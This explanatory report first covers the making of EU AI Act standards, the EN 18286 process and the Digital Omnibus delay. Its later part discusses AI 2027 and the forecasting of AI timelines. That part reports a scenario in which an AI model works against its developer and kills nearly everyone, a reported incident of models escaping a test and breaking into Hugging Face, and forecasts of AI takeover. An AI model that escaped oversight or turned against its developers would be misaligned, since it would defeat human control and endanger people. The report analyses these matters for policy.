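The European Commission starts the process by sending the standards bodies a formal request that lists the subjects to cover and sets a deadline. Its first request on AI dates from 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act came into force, and its *Standardisation request AI Act* replaced that request in 2025.

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they had set up in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards bodies. An engineer in Munich, for example, would join a committee at DIN, the German body, which agrees on a German position and appoints experts to the European working groups. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025) reports more than 300 experts from 24 countries, with over 1,000 more in these national "mirror committees".

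The working groups draft by consensus, revising until nobody maintains a serious objection. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the law and point out where a draft departs from it, but they don't write the text or vote.

A finished draft goes to public enquiry. The national bodies circulate it, collect comments from anyone interested and vote on it. After the working group has dealt with the comments, the national bodies hold a formal vote. The standard passes if at least 55% of the votes cast are in favour and the countries in favour have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting.

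The Commission then assesses the text against a checklist, which includes whether the requirements are clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether different testers could reproduce the tests. If the text passes, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard its legal force. From then on, the authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they can show otherwise. If the European Parliament or a member state later objects to a cited standard, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

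Harmonised standards are voluntary. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised standards*, a company may choose another technical solution to show that it complies. In practice, it must then build its own argument for each requirement, which the regulator may reject. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations developing AI, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act.

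### The quality management standard

EN 18286, the quality management standard drafted by JTC 21's Working Group 2, was the first AI Act standard to complete all these steps. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. Like the rest of the set, the standard missed the first deadline of April 2025, which the Commission extended to August 2026 in its second request.

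The draft entered public enquiry on 30 October 2025. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a guide by the law firm CMS, gave 27 December as the closing date, but the national standards bodies ran their own consultations. DIN (2026) offered the German edition for sale from €149.80 and took comments until 20 April 2026, while the Greek standards body posted the text online.

CEN's catalogue entry for the draft standard, *prEN 18286* (2025), listed a planned publication date of 31 January 2027, but the standard came out six months earlier. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the standards retailer iTeh. CEN and CENELEC adopted the text on 12 July, and BSI, the British standards body, reported its publication on 24 July in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). The Commission cited the standard on 14 October, according to Digital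 Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

The whole process took just under three years and five months and missed its deadlines, the first of which had allowed 23 months. It was still quicker than the average European standard, which takes six years according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

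### From a phrase in the law to a check

Article 17 lists, only in general terms, what a quality management system must include, such as an "accountability framework" and procedures for reporting serious incidents. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went to enquiry, has a clause for each subject and an annex matching the clauses to the Act. The right-hand column below gives examples of what an auditor could ask to see; it does not quote the standard.

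| Article 17 of the Act | Clause in the 2025 draft | Evidence an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability framework for managers and staff | 5.3, roles, responsibility and authorities | A named person for each task, with the power to carry it out |
| Tests before, during and after development | 8.4, verification and validation | A dated test plan with pass marks, written before the results came in |
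| Procedures for data management | 8.5, data management | A record of where each training dataset came from |
| Procedures for reporting serious incidents | 9.5, reporting serious incidents | A log with the date of discovery and the date of the report |

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and on 3 March it establishes that the software has been illegally marking down applicants from one ethnic group. The Act normally allows 15 days to report a serious incident, so the company should notify the authorities by 18 March. A requirement that the company "has procedures for reporting" is hard to test, but an auditor can check whether it has a written procedure, whether somebody is in charge of it, and whether the log shows that the company reported the incident within 15 days of establishing it.

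The draft's definitions also affect what companies must do. It defines a complaint as a statement that an AI system breaks the applicable rules or has caused harm, whoever makes it. A company selling hiring software would fail to meet the standard if it recorded complaints from employers but ignored those from rejected applicants. The draft also treats quality as compliance with the Act. An ordinary quality standard would start from customer satisfaction, and an employer might be satisfied with software that discriminates.

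Meeting this kind of standard shows that a company follows the required procedures but gives little evidence of how good its product is. A provider could keep flawless records of a ranking tool that is hardly better than chance. Other standards, which JTC 21 was still writing when this draft went out, cover how accurate or robust a system must be. For an explanation of fundamental rights, the draft refers readers to an annex of the risk management standard, prEN 18228, then still a working draft.

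### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, argues that large technology companies dominate JTC 21. Its sample included 23 academics (16%) and 13 civil society representatives (9%), according to the article *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. These figures imply a sample of about 144 people, roughly half the number of experts CADE reported. Bram Vranken, a researcher at the group, called delegating public policymaking to a private body "deeply problematic".

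JTC 21's own survey, launched in March 2025, suggests the opposite. The Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because an independent expert can be a consultant with corporate clients. The group has demanded that consultants disclose who those clients are. Outsiders can't settle the question, because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login and shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. The committee's code of conduct also forbids members to reveal who said what in meetings without consent.

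Time is the most obvious obstacle for civil society groups. JTC 21 held four-day plenaries in Stavanger in May 2025 and in Copenhagen that November, on top of its working group meetings, and a standard takes years to develop. A large company can make this part of an employee's job, but a small charity has to take someone off other work. An evaluation the Commission published in June 2025 also found that these groups struggle with the cost of taking part and lack skills in standardisation.

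The EU pays four organisations to represent consumers, trade unions, the environment and small firms in standards work. On average, the consumer body ANEC gets €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) €366,000. The grants have to cover every subject of European standards work, so only part of the money can go to AI. The Commission says the grants offset most of the cost. Only national bodies can vote on a standard, so none of the four has a vote.

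They do have some influence inside the committee. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that wrote the quality management standard (Working Group 2). ANEC contributed to the standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. But the 2025 draft put its procedure for consulting affected people about their rights in an "informative" annex, so providers may ignore it and still comply.

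The Commission defends industry's role on the grounds that companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. The EU's rules for expert groups exclude people with conflicts of interest, so applying them here would exclude AI providers. Oracle, one of the companies on the committee, says its participation helps to make standards "ethical, trustworthy, and accessible". Technical knowledge is a good reason to include companies, since a committee without engineers who build these systems would probably write tests that nobody could run. But that doesn't justify secrecy, because JTC 21 could publish its members' employers without excluding anyone. On disclosure, the Commission mainly cites commercial concerns. It says it would first have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC's national members, which sell standards.

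Corporate Europe Observatory took this dispute to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. Two months earlier it had asked the Commission for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, and in late August the Commission replied that the department in charge did not receive them directly. The Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to harmonised standards that are part of EU law. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court had not decided whether this extends to papers from the drafting stage. The Commission thinks it does not, because a draft has no legal effect.

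Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission reviews the substance of standards properly and is working to involve civil society more. Anjinho also suggested several ways to open up the process, and publicised them two days later in the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the minutes are still not public.

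### Why the standards were late

The standards were visibly in trouble well before anyone proposed delaying the law. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together. By April, the standards bodies were saying that the work would probably run into 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, Euronews).

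JTC 21's secretariat gave its own explanation to national officials that September, in slides circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). It said that the subject was technically complex and new, that consensus took time, and that many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. The secretariat had an interest in blaming the task rather than its own management, but the explanation is plausible. It also points to a trade-off, because bringing in more newcomers, as civil society groups want, tends to slow the work down.

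The Commission's timetable made matters worse. The Commission requested the standards before negotiators had agreed on the Act, so the committee spent its first year working from a law that was still changing. The final text appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024, nine months before the deadline.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a package of measures they called exceptional. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of already active experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026. A year later the Commission proposed changing the rules for all European standards. According to The Brussels Times, it wants clearer deadlines, a role for other standards organisations, and an average time of four years.

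### The Digital Omnibus

When JTC 21 met in Copenhagen from 18 to 21 November 2025, the Commission stressed how urgently it needed the overdue standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. On 19 November, the Commission presented its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital rules, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. Part of the package postponed the duties that the standards were meant to support.

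Parliament and the Council adopted that part in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for many high-risk systems would have begun.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

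In the recitals, the part of an EU law that explains its purpose, the legislators blamed late standards, late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. The heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, had also publicly called for a two-year pause in July 2025. The Commission rejected a pause at the time but proposed one four months later.

Some delay was likely even if no company had written to Brussels. The draft standards were in trouble five months before the letter, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission had not cited a single AI Act standard. Without the Omnibus, thousands of providers would have had to comply that day with no recognised way to show that they did. These dates don't fit well with the view that the companies got their way and the standards were an excuse.

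But late standards didn't oblige the EU to delay the law, because the duties never legally depended on them. Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption of compliance. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to write any, though it might issue guidance instead. Writing specifications for every requirement in a few months would have been difficult, and the Commission has far fewer engineers than JTC 21. Still, the EU chose to delay the law, which was the option industry preferred.

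The length of the delay is also hard to explain by standards alone. Under the Commission's original proposal, the duties would have started six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council turned these deadlines into fixed dates, so companies get the whole delay even if every standard arrives early. Fixed dates do make planning easier, which is the legislators' stated reason, so the change need not be the result of lobbying.

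Other parts of the regulation are unrelated to the late standards. Legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component, which takes some systems out of the high-risk class, moved machinery under separate rules, and softened the duty to train staff in using AI. Business groups had long complained about overlapping rules of this kind. Late standards are probably the main reason for the delay, but pressure from business and from governments worried about competitiveness better explains the other changes. The public record is not enough to determine how much of that pressure came from lobbyists and how much from politicians who already agreed with them.

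EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard under the Act, and it covers only one of the Act's duties. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it one of the first building blocks of a larger set of standards, which also covers risk management, cybersecurity and logging. The target for the others is the end of 2026. If they arrived on time and the Commission again took three months to assess them, it would cite them around the end of March 2027, eight months before the first duties apply. Each further month of drafting would leave companies one month less to prepare.

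### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the EU used a much faster method. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act, appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, to write a Code of Practice. About a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented on successive drafts. The work began at the end of September 2024, and the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline.

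It was quicker mainly because the chairs could decide. They had to listen to the participants but didn't need their consensus or the votes of national bodies. Civil society groups could also comment on drafts without joining a national committee. Corporate Europe Observatory criticised this process too, because the companies that build the models had separate workshops with the chairs.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk, mainly those above the Act's compute threshold, and requires their developers to keep a safety framework. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

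Meta could refuse to sign the Code because it is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply, while Meta has to do so in some other way. Signing still counts for less than following a harmonised standard, because a code of practice gives no presumption of compliance. The Act originally allowed the Commission to give a code general validity throughout the EU, but the Omnibus removed that power.

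Writing the Code quickly also left some questions unresolved. Measure 8.1 requires a developer to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Fifteen months after the Code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still addressing how to interpret this requirement, and gave developers a detailed checklist. A standards committee would have argued about such questions before publication, but because the chairs published first, developers at least had a text to work with when their duties began in August 2025.

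### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

Two better-known documents came out in 2023, before the AI Act was law, and do not depend on it. ISO/IEC 42001, from the international standards bodies, sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation, and an outside auditor can certify that a company meets them. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), arranges the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It suggests outcomes but offers no certification.

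| | Who wrote it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | European committee, at the Commission's request | Presumption of compliance with the requirements it covers |
| Code of Practice | Independent chairs appointed by the AI Office | One accepted way to show compliance, without a presumption |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International committee | None of its own, but companies can be certified |
| NIST framework | US government agency, after public consultation | None of its own |

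Companies use these documents because customers ask for them, or to show that they took reasonable care. A legislature can also give them legal weight. Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination, as first passed, made it easier for a company to defend itself if it followed either one. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that firms are unsure which standards to follow, and cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects.

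The Commission considered adopting ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, which would have saved JTC 21 a lot of work, but decided against it because the standard and the AI Act have different aims and define risk differently. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, while the Act defines it as the likelihood and severity of harm, including harm to people outside the organisation. A company could manage risk well in ISO's sense by buying insurance against lawsuits from rejected job applicants, but this would do nothing for the applicants. Companies already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can probably reuse some of their paperwork, since an annex to the draft of EN 18286 shows how the two standards correspond, but the certificate gives them no presumption of compliance with the Act.

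## AI 2027 and the use of forecasts in policy

European legislators had to set dates for the AI Act without knowing when its standards would be ready. Forecasters try to predict when new AI abilities will arrive, which is harder. Their best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over its programming and then its research. By the end of 2027 in the scenario, these systems far surpass people at everything.

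*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. His co-authors were Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean.

### How the authors built the scenario

Five technical forecasts accompanied the story. According to a resource page from SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, they cover computing power, timelines, takeoff, the goals AI systems might acquire, and security. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching people to far exceeding them.

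For its first two years, AI 2027 mostly extends trends, such as the growth of training compute and the length of the programming tasks that models can finish. From 2027 it depends on a model of AI speeding up AI research. It estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divides by the speed-up that AI would provide. For example, if people would need four years to turn an AI that programs better than any engineer into one that does research better than any scientist, and AI makes research eight times faster, the step takes six months. The better AI then speeds up the next step even more, so small changes in the early assumptions have large effects on the later dates.

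AI 2027 relied on expert judgement where trends were not enough. Lifland has a strong record in forecasting competitions, and the company FutureSearch contributed its own forecasts. More than 200 people, including policymakers, also took part in the team's tabletop exercise, acting out the decisions of companies and governments.

AI 2027 is a scenario written one period at a time, with each period based on what would plausibly follow from the last. The story splits in late 2027, when OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, finds evidence that its best model is working against it. In one ending, the company carries on, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and rebuilds its systems so that people can follow their reasoning, and a small group of people keeps control.

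*AI 2027* says in a footnote that its scenario showed roughly the authors' mode, the single date they thought most likely, and that their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. It comes after the mode when the forecaster thinks AI could take much longer than expected but not much less time. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) quoted an interview in which Kokotajlo was less careful, predicting AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". Many readers took the year in the title as the prediction.

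In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland described a trade-off between detail and likelihood. A detailed story makes its authors take positions that others can test, but it is less likely to be true than a vague statement. *AI 2027* has many more than ten steps, and even a story with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has only about an 11% chance of happening in full.

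Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario in 2021, covering the years to 2026, that anticipated chatbots and models that reason in steps. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* compares it to a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years, though Alexander, who writes that blog, is also a co-author of AI 2027. One good scenario is a short track record, but few people have written even one.

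### METR's time horizon

Much of this forecasting rests on a measure called the time horizon, which METR, the group that proposed company safety frameworks, published in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR paid skilled people to do software tasks and timed them. It then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to task length.

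A five-hour horizon means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people five hours. Human time measures how hard the task is, and the model itself may finish in minutes. The horizon for 80% reliability is much shorter.

In 2025, METR estimated a horizon of a little under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model it tested, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the more recent doubling time lower, at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that in December 2025 METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out nine months before that model, so each doubling took about four months. Extrapolating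 at that rate gives a horizon of about 40 hours by December 2026.

Forecasts that use this measure are very sensitive to the doubling time. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Starting from one hour, the number of doublings needed is:

log₂(167 ÷ 1) ≈ **7.4 doublings**

| | Each doubling takes 7 months | Each doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 52 months | 30 months |
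| Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 38 months | 22 months |

Counted from February 2025, the first row's dates are June 2029 and August 2027. The second row matters because AI that helps with research should make later doublings faster. But if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months in one case and 40 in the other. An infinite horizon may mean an AI that can do any task a person can, however long. The shape of such a curve can determine the date almost regardless of what the latest models can do.

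The AI Futures Project concedes much of this. Its August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), says that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon, if any, would let a company replace its programmers with AI, and people strongly disagree about how much the trend should bend upwards.

They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track the uplift minus 1 and estimate how quickly that doubles. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today, that figure is 0.5. After two doublings it is 2, and engineers work three times as fast as they would without AI. Coding uplift is closer than a test score to what the forecast is about, but it is harder for outsiders to observe.

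### How the dates moved

The group has revised its dates in both directions.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI better than humans at everything | End of 2027 "or so" (Kokotajlo), with the group's medians somewhat later |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
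| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors), without a deliberate slowdown |

The milestones differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher comes later, when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

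The later dates attracted press coverage around the end of 2025. In January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct common misunderstandings. They explained that their forecasts had shifted gradually, not dramatically as some readers had thought. To reduce confusion, they also changed the default settings of their online model from Lifland's estimates to Kokotajlo's. A policymaker who visited the website before and after this change would have seen different forecasts, even though the difference did not come from new evidence.

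The April revision shows how judgement enters these models. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) switched to METR's new version of the measure, added recent AI models and shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

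### The scenario against events

*AI 2027* got the broad course of 2025 and 2026 right. In its scenario, AI agents struggle with everyday tasks in 2025 but become increasingly useful to programmers, and in 2026 the agents speed up research at OpenBrain, a fictional AI company. In reality, coding agents had become a large business by early 2026.

In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt judged that AI was progressing somewhat faster than in earlier years, but not much faster, and that there had been no very large jumps. But by April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues had found that agentic coding had advanced faster than they expected over the previous three to five months.

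In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of this acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times, which is consistent with taking 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). The update estimates that this is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

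They added that this holds only if METR is right, and METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Applying the same conversion to that range gives a speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4. At the lower end, AI research would hardly be ahead of the scenario, in which it is already accelerating quickly.

The scenario did worse on particular events, as its authors presumably expected. Its main security crisis is China's theft of OpenBrain's model weights in early 2027. Nothing in its account of 2026 resembles the July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. A government that had prepared only for the scenario's crisis would have been guarding against spies when the models escaped. That difference may matter more for planning than whether the dates were five months off.

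Many other people revised their forecasts after METR's estimate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. He also lists many sceptics. The agreement among those who revised their forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them were reacting to the same report about one company.

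### Surveys and prediction platforms

Other methods give later dates. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey the year before gave 2060. In an April 2026 review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues treat the 2023 survey as the most recent large one, although its answers predate almost all the progress that *AI 2027* relies on.

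The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the survey asked about the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, the median was 2116. Quoting one of these dates without its question can mislead readers by 69 years.

Prediction platforms combine the forecasts of anyone who takes part and usually reward accuracy. On Metaculus, one of the largest, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across a wide range of work, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus has a good record on short-term questions, but it has to define AGI by checkable tests, which are easier to meet than most definitions of the term, so its dates are probably too early. Betting markets have a further problem with distant questions because few people want to tie up money for decades.

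All these methods have moved in the same direction, which Sarma and colleagues take as a real signal, but they are much less impressed by the methods themselves. Their main complaint is that almost none of these forecasts has come due, so nobody can tell which forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Leading tests of AI ability often stop being useful within two years because AI systems get nearly everything right. And no outside body checks the most influential models of AI progress the way others check climate or economic models.

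Language models wrote most of the review's prose. Its human authors directed the models, checked the facts and removed some invented citations. They found no sign that using the models had biased the analysis, but acknowledged that the models might share blind spots.

More debate may not settle these questions. In one tournament, skilled forecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured argument. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. A government could also decide in advance which events would make it reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects unaided.

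### Objections to the model

FutureSearch contributed to the AI 2027 scenario but disagreed with it from the start. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, the company gave a significant chance that leading laboratories would soon use superhuman coders on a large scale, but a lower chance than the AI Futures team did.

Another objection is that AI may learn some parts of research more slowly than others. A model improves quickly at work that a computer can score, such as making a program run faster. But much research depends on judging whether a good score reflects anything useful in the world, which is slow and expensive to check. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures model to separate these skills and assumes that judgment improves at a sixth of the rate of skill at scorable work. Under that assumption, AI able to match top experts at nearly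 all cognitive work arrives in February 2029. With equal rates, the adapted model gives June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's own median of July 2027.

Changing one debatable assumption therefore moves the date by 20 months, and there is little data to help choose between the two values. This sensitivity is a fair criticism of the forecasts' precision, but less so of their urgency, because few governments could prepare in time for either date.

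Some critics doubt the feedback loop altogether. In September 2026 the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam presented a sceptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. METR's estimate six weeks later is evidence that AI now speeds up AI research at one company. It doesn't show whether each gain will lead to a larger one, as an explosion would require.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known alternative view comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, who published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" twelve days after *AI 2027*. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. They argue that after models improve, companies must still build products on them, and people and institutions must reorganise their work to use those products. Regulation, liability and ordinary caution slow this process most where mistakes are dangerous.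 They therefore recommend policies that make society more resilient to many possible harms, and are wary of drastic measures to prevent superintelligence.

Some historical evidence supports them. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after first adoption. But they also note that software spreads much faster than wiring. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

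The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which calls the disagreement "paradigmatic". The group expects that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, ending with models so capable that present-day arguments about what AI can't do no longer apply. An AI that could redesign a factory and direct the work would not need to wait for managers to learn how. The range of 2 to 10 years is much wider than the title *AI 2027* suggests, and at the 10-year end the two camps would agree on much near-term policy.

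Part of the dispute is about which event to forecast. A computer scientist may predict AGI by 2030 and an economist may predict no major effect on jobs before 2045, and both could be right. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, argues that many people who aren't very worried about AI have come to expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to change the physical world. She suggests asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics would make in one calendar year once AI can do all their intellectual work. If the answer is two, governments have time to react, but if it is fifty, they have to act before AGI arrives. This question is more useful to policymakers than the date of AGI because the right policy depends directly on the answer.

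### Readers in government

*AI 2027* reached senior politicians quickly. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. California Assembly committee staff also cited *AI 2027* in connection with SB 53.

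Both cases are good evidence that forecasts got attention, but not that they changed anyone's decision. Vance had read the scenario, in which the race with China is the main reason for not slowing down, and he gave the same reason for doubting that a pause was possible. He may well have believed that already. The main contents of the bill before the California staff came from elsewhere.

There is better evidence that beliefs about timing can change what officials recommend. Sarma and colleagues describe exercises in 2024 in which participants' policy proposals varied greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. But participants in an exercise don't have to win votes or secure funding for their proposals.

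The forecasters have also proposed policies. Before the scenario came out, Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball argued for transparency rules in Time magazine. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). After METR's estimate, Nikola Jurkovic, who wrote the original timelines forecast with Lifland, went further. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) advised people without technical training to press AI companies, California or the federal government for an aggressive slowdown or a pause within 6 to 12 months.

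Forecasters who campaign for a pause have a motive to predict early dates. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues published later dates around the end of 2025, even though doing so weakened their case and drew unwelcome headlines, and they post their models for anyone to rerun. Their forecast for 2027 is also specific enough to be proved right or wrong soon, but if governments or companies slow development first, nobody will be able to tell whether it would have been right.

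### Estimating the effect of a delay

A forecast that AI will reach some ability in 2027 is of limited use to legislators deciding whether to pass a law. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions instead, such as how a particular action would change the date. The AI Futures Project answered such a question in December 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

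Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the delay.

The number is so small mainly because Anthropic did not stop its other research. During the six weeks its staff can go on running experiments and finding better algorithms, with help from the models they already have. When pretraining begins in January, it can use what they have learned. The delay therefore costs only the extra help that the new model would have given if it had been ready six weeks sooner. As a rough illustration, if that help would have made research 6% faster:

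42 days × 6% ≈ **2.5 days**

The full model is far more detailed, but its answer depends on this kind of assumption. According to ronbodkin, it also uses a fixed projection of growth in computing power, so delaying one training run doesn't reduce the chips available in the model. If Anthropic had switched off its chips for six weeks, or stopped all research on more capable models, the delay would have been much longer.

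Lifland and his colleagues used similar modelling to compare other measures:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run delayed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before each new model may assist AI research | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90-day wait on the same terms | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |
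| Cap of 15% on the share of compute used for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year until the intelligence explosion |

A waiting period slows progress more than delaying a single run does because it applies to every new model, including those that arrive when progress is fastest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures model themselves and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is shorter than one might expect because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

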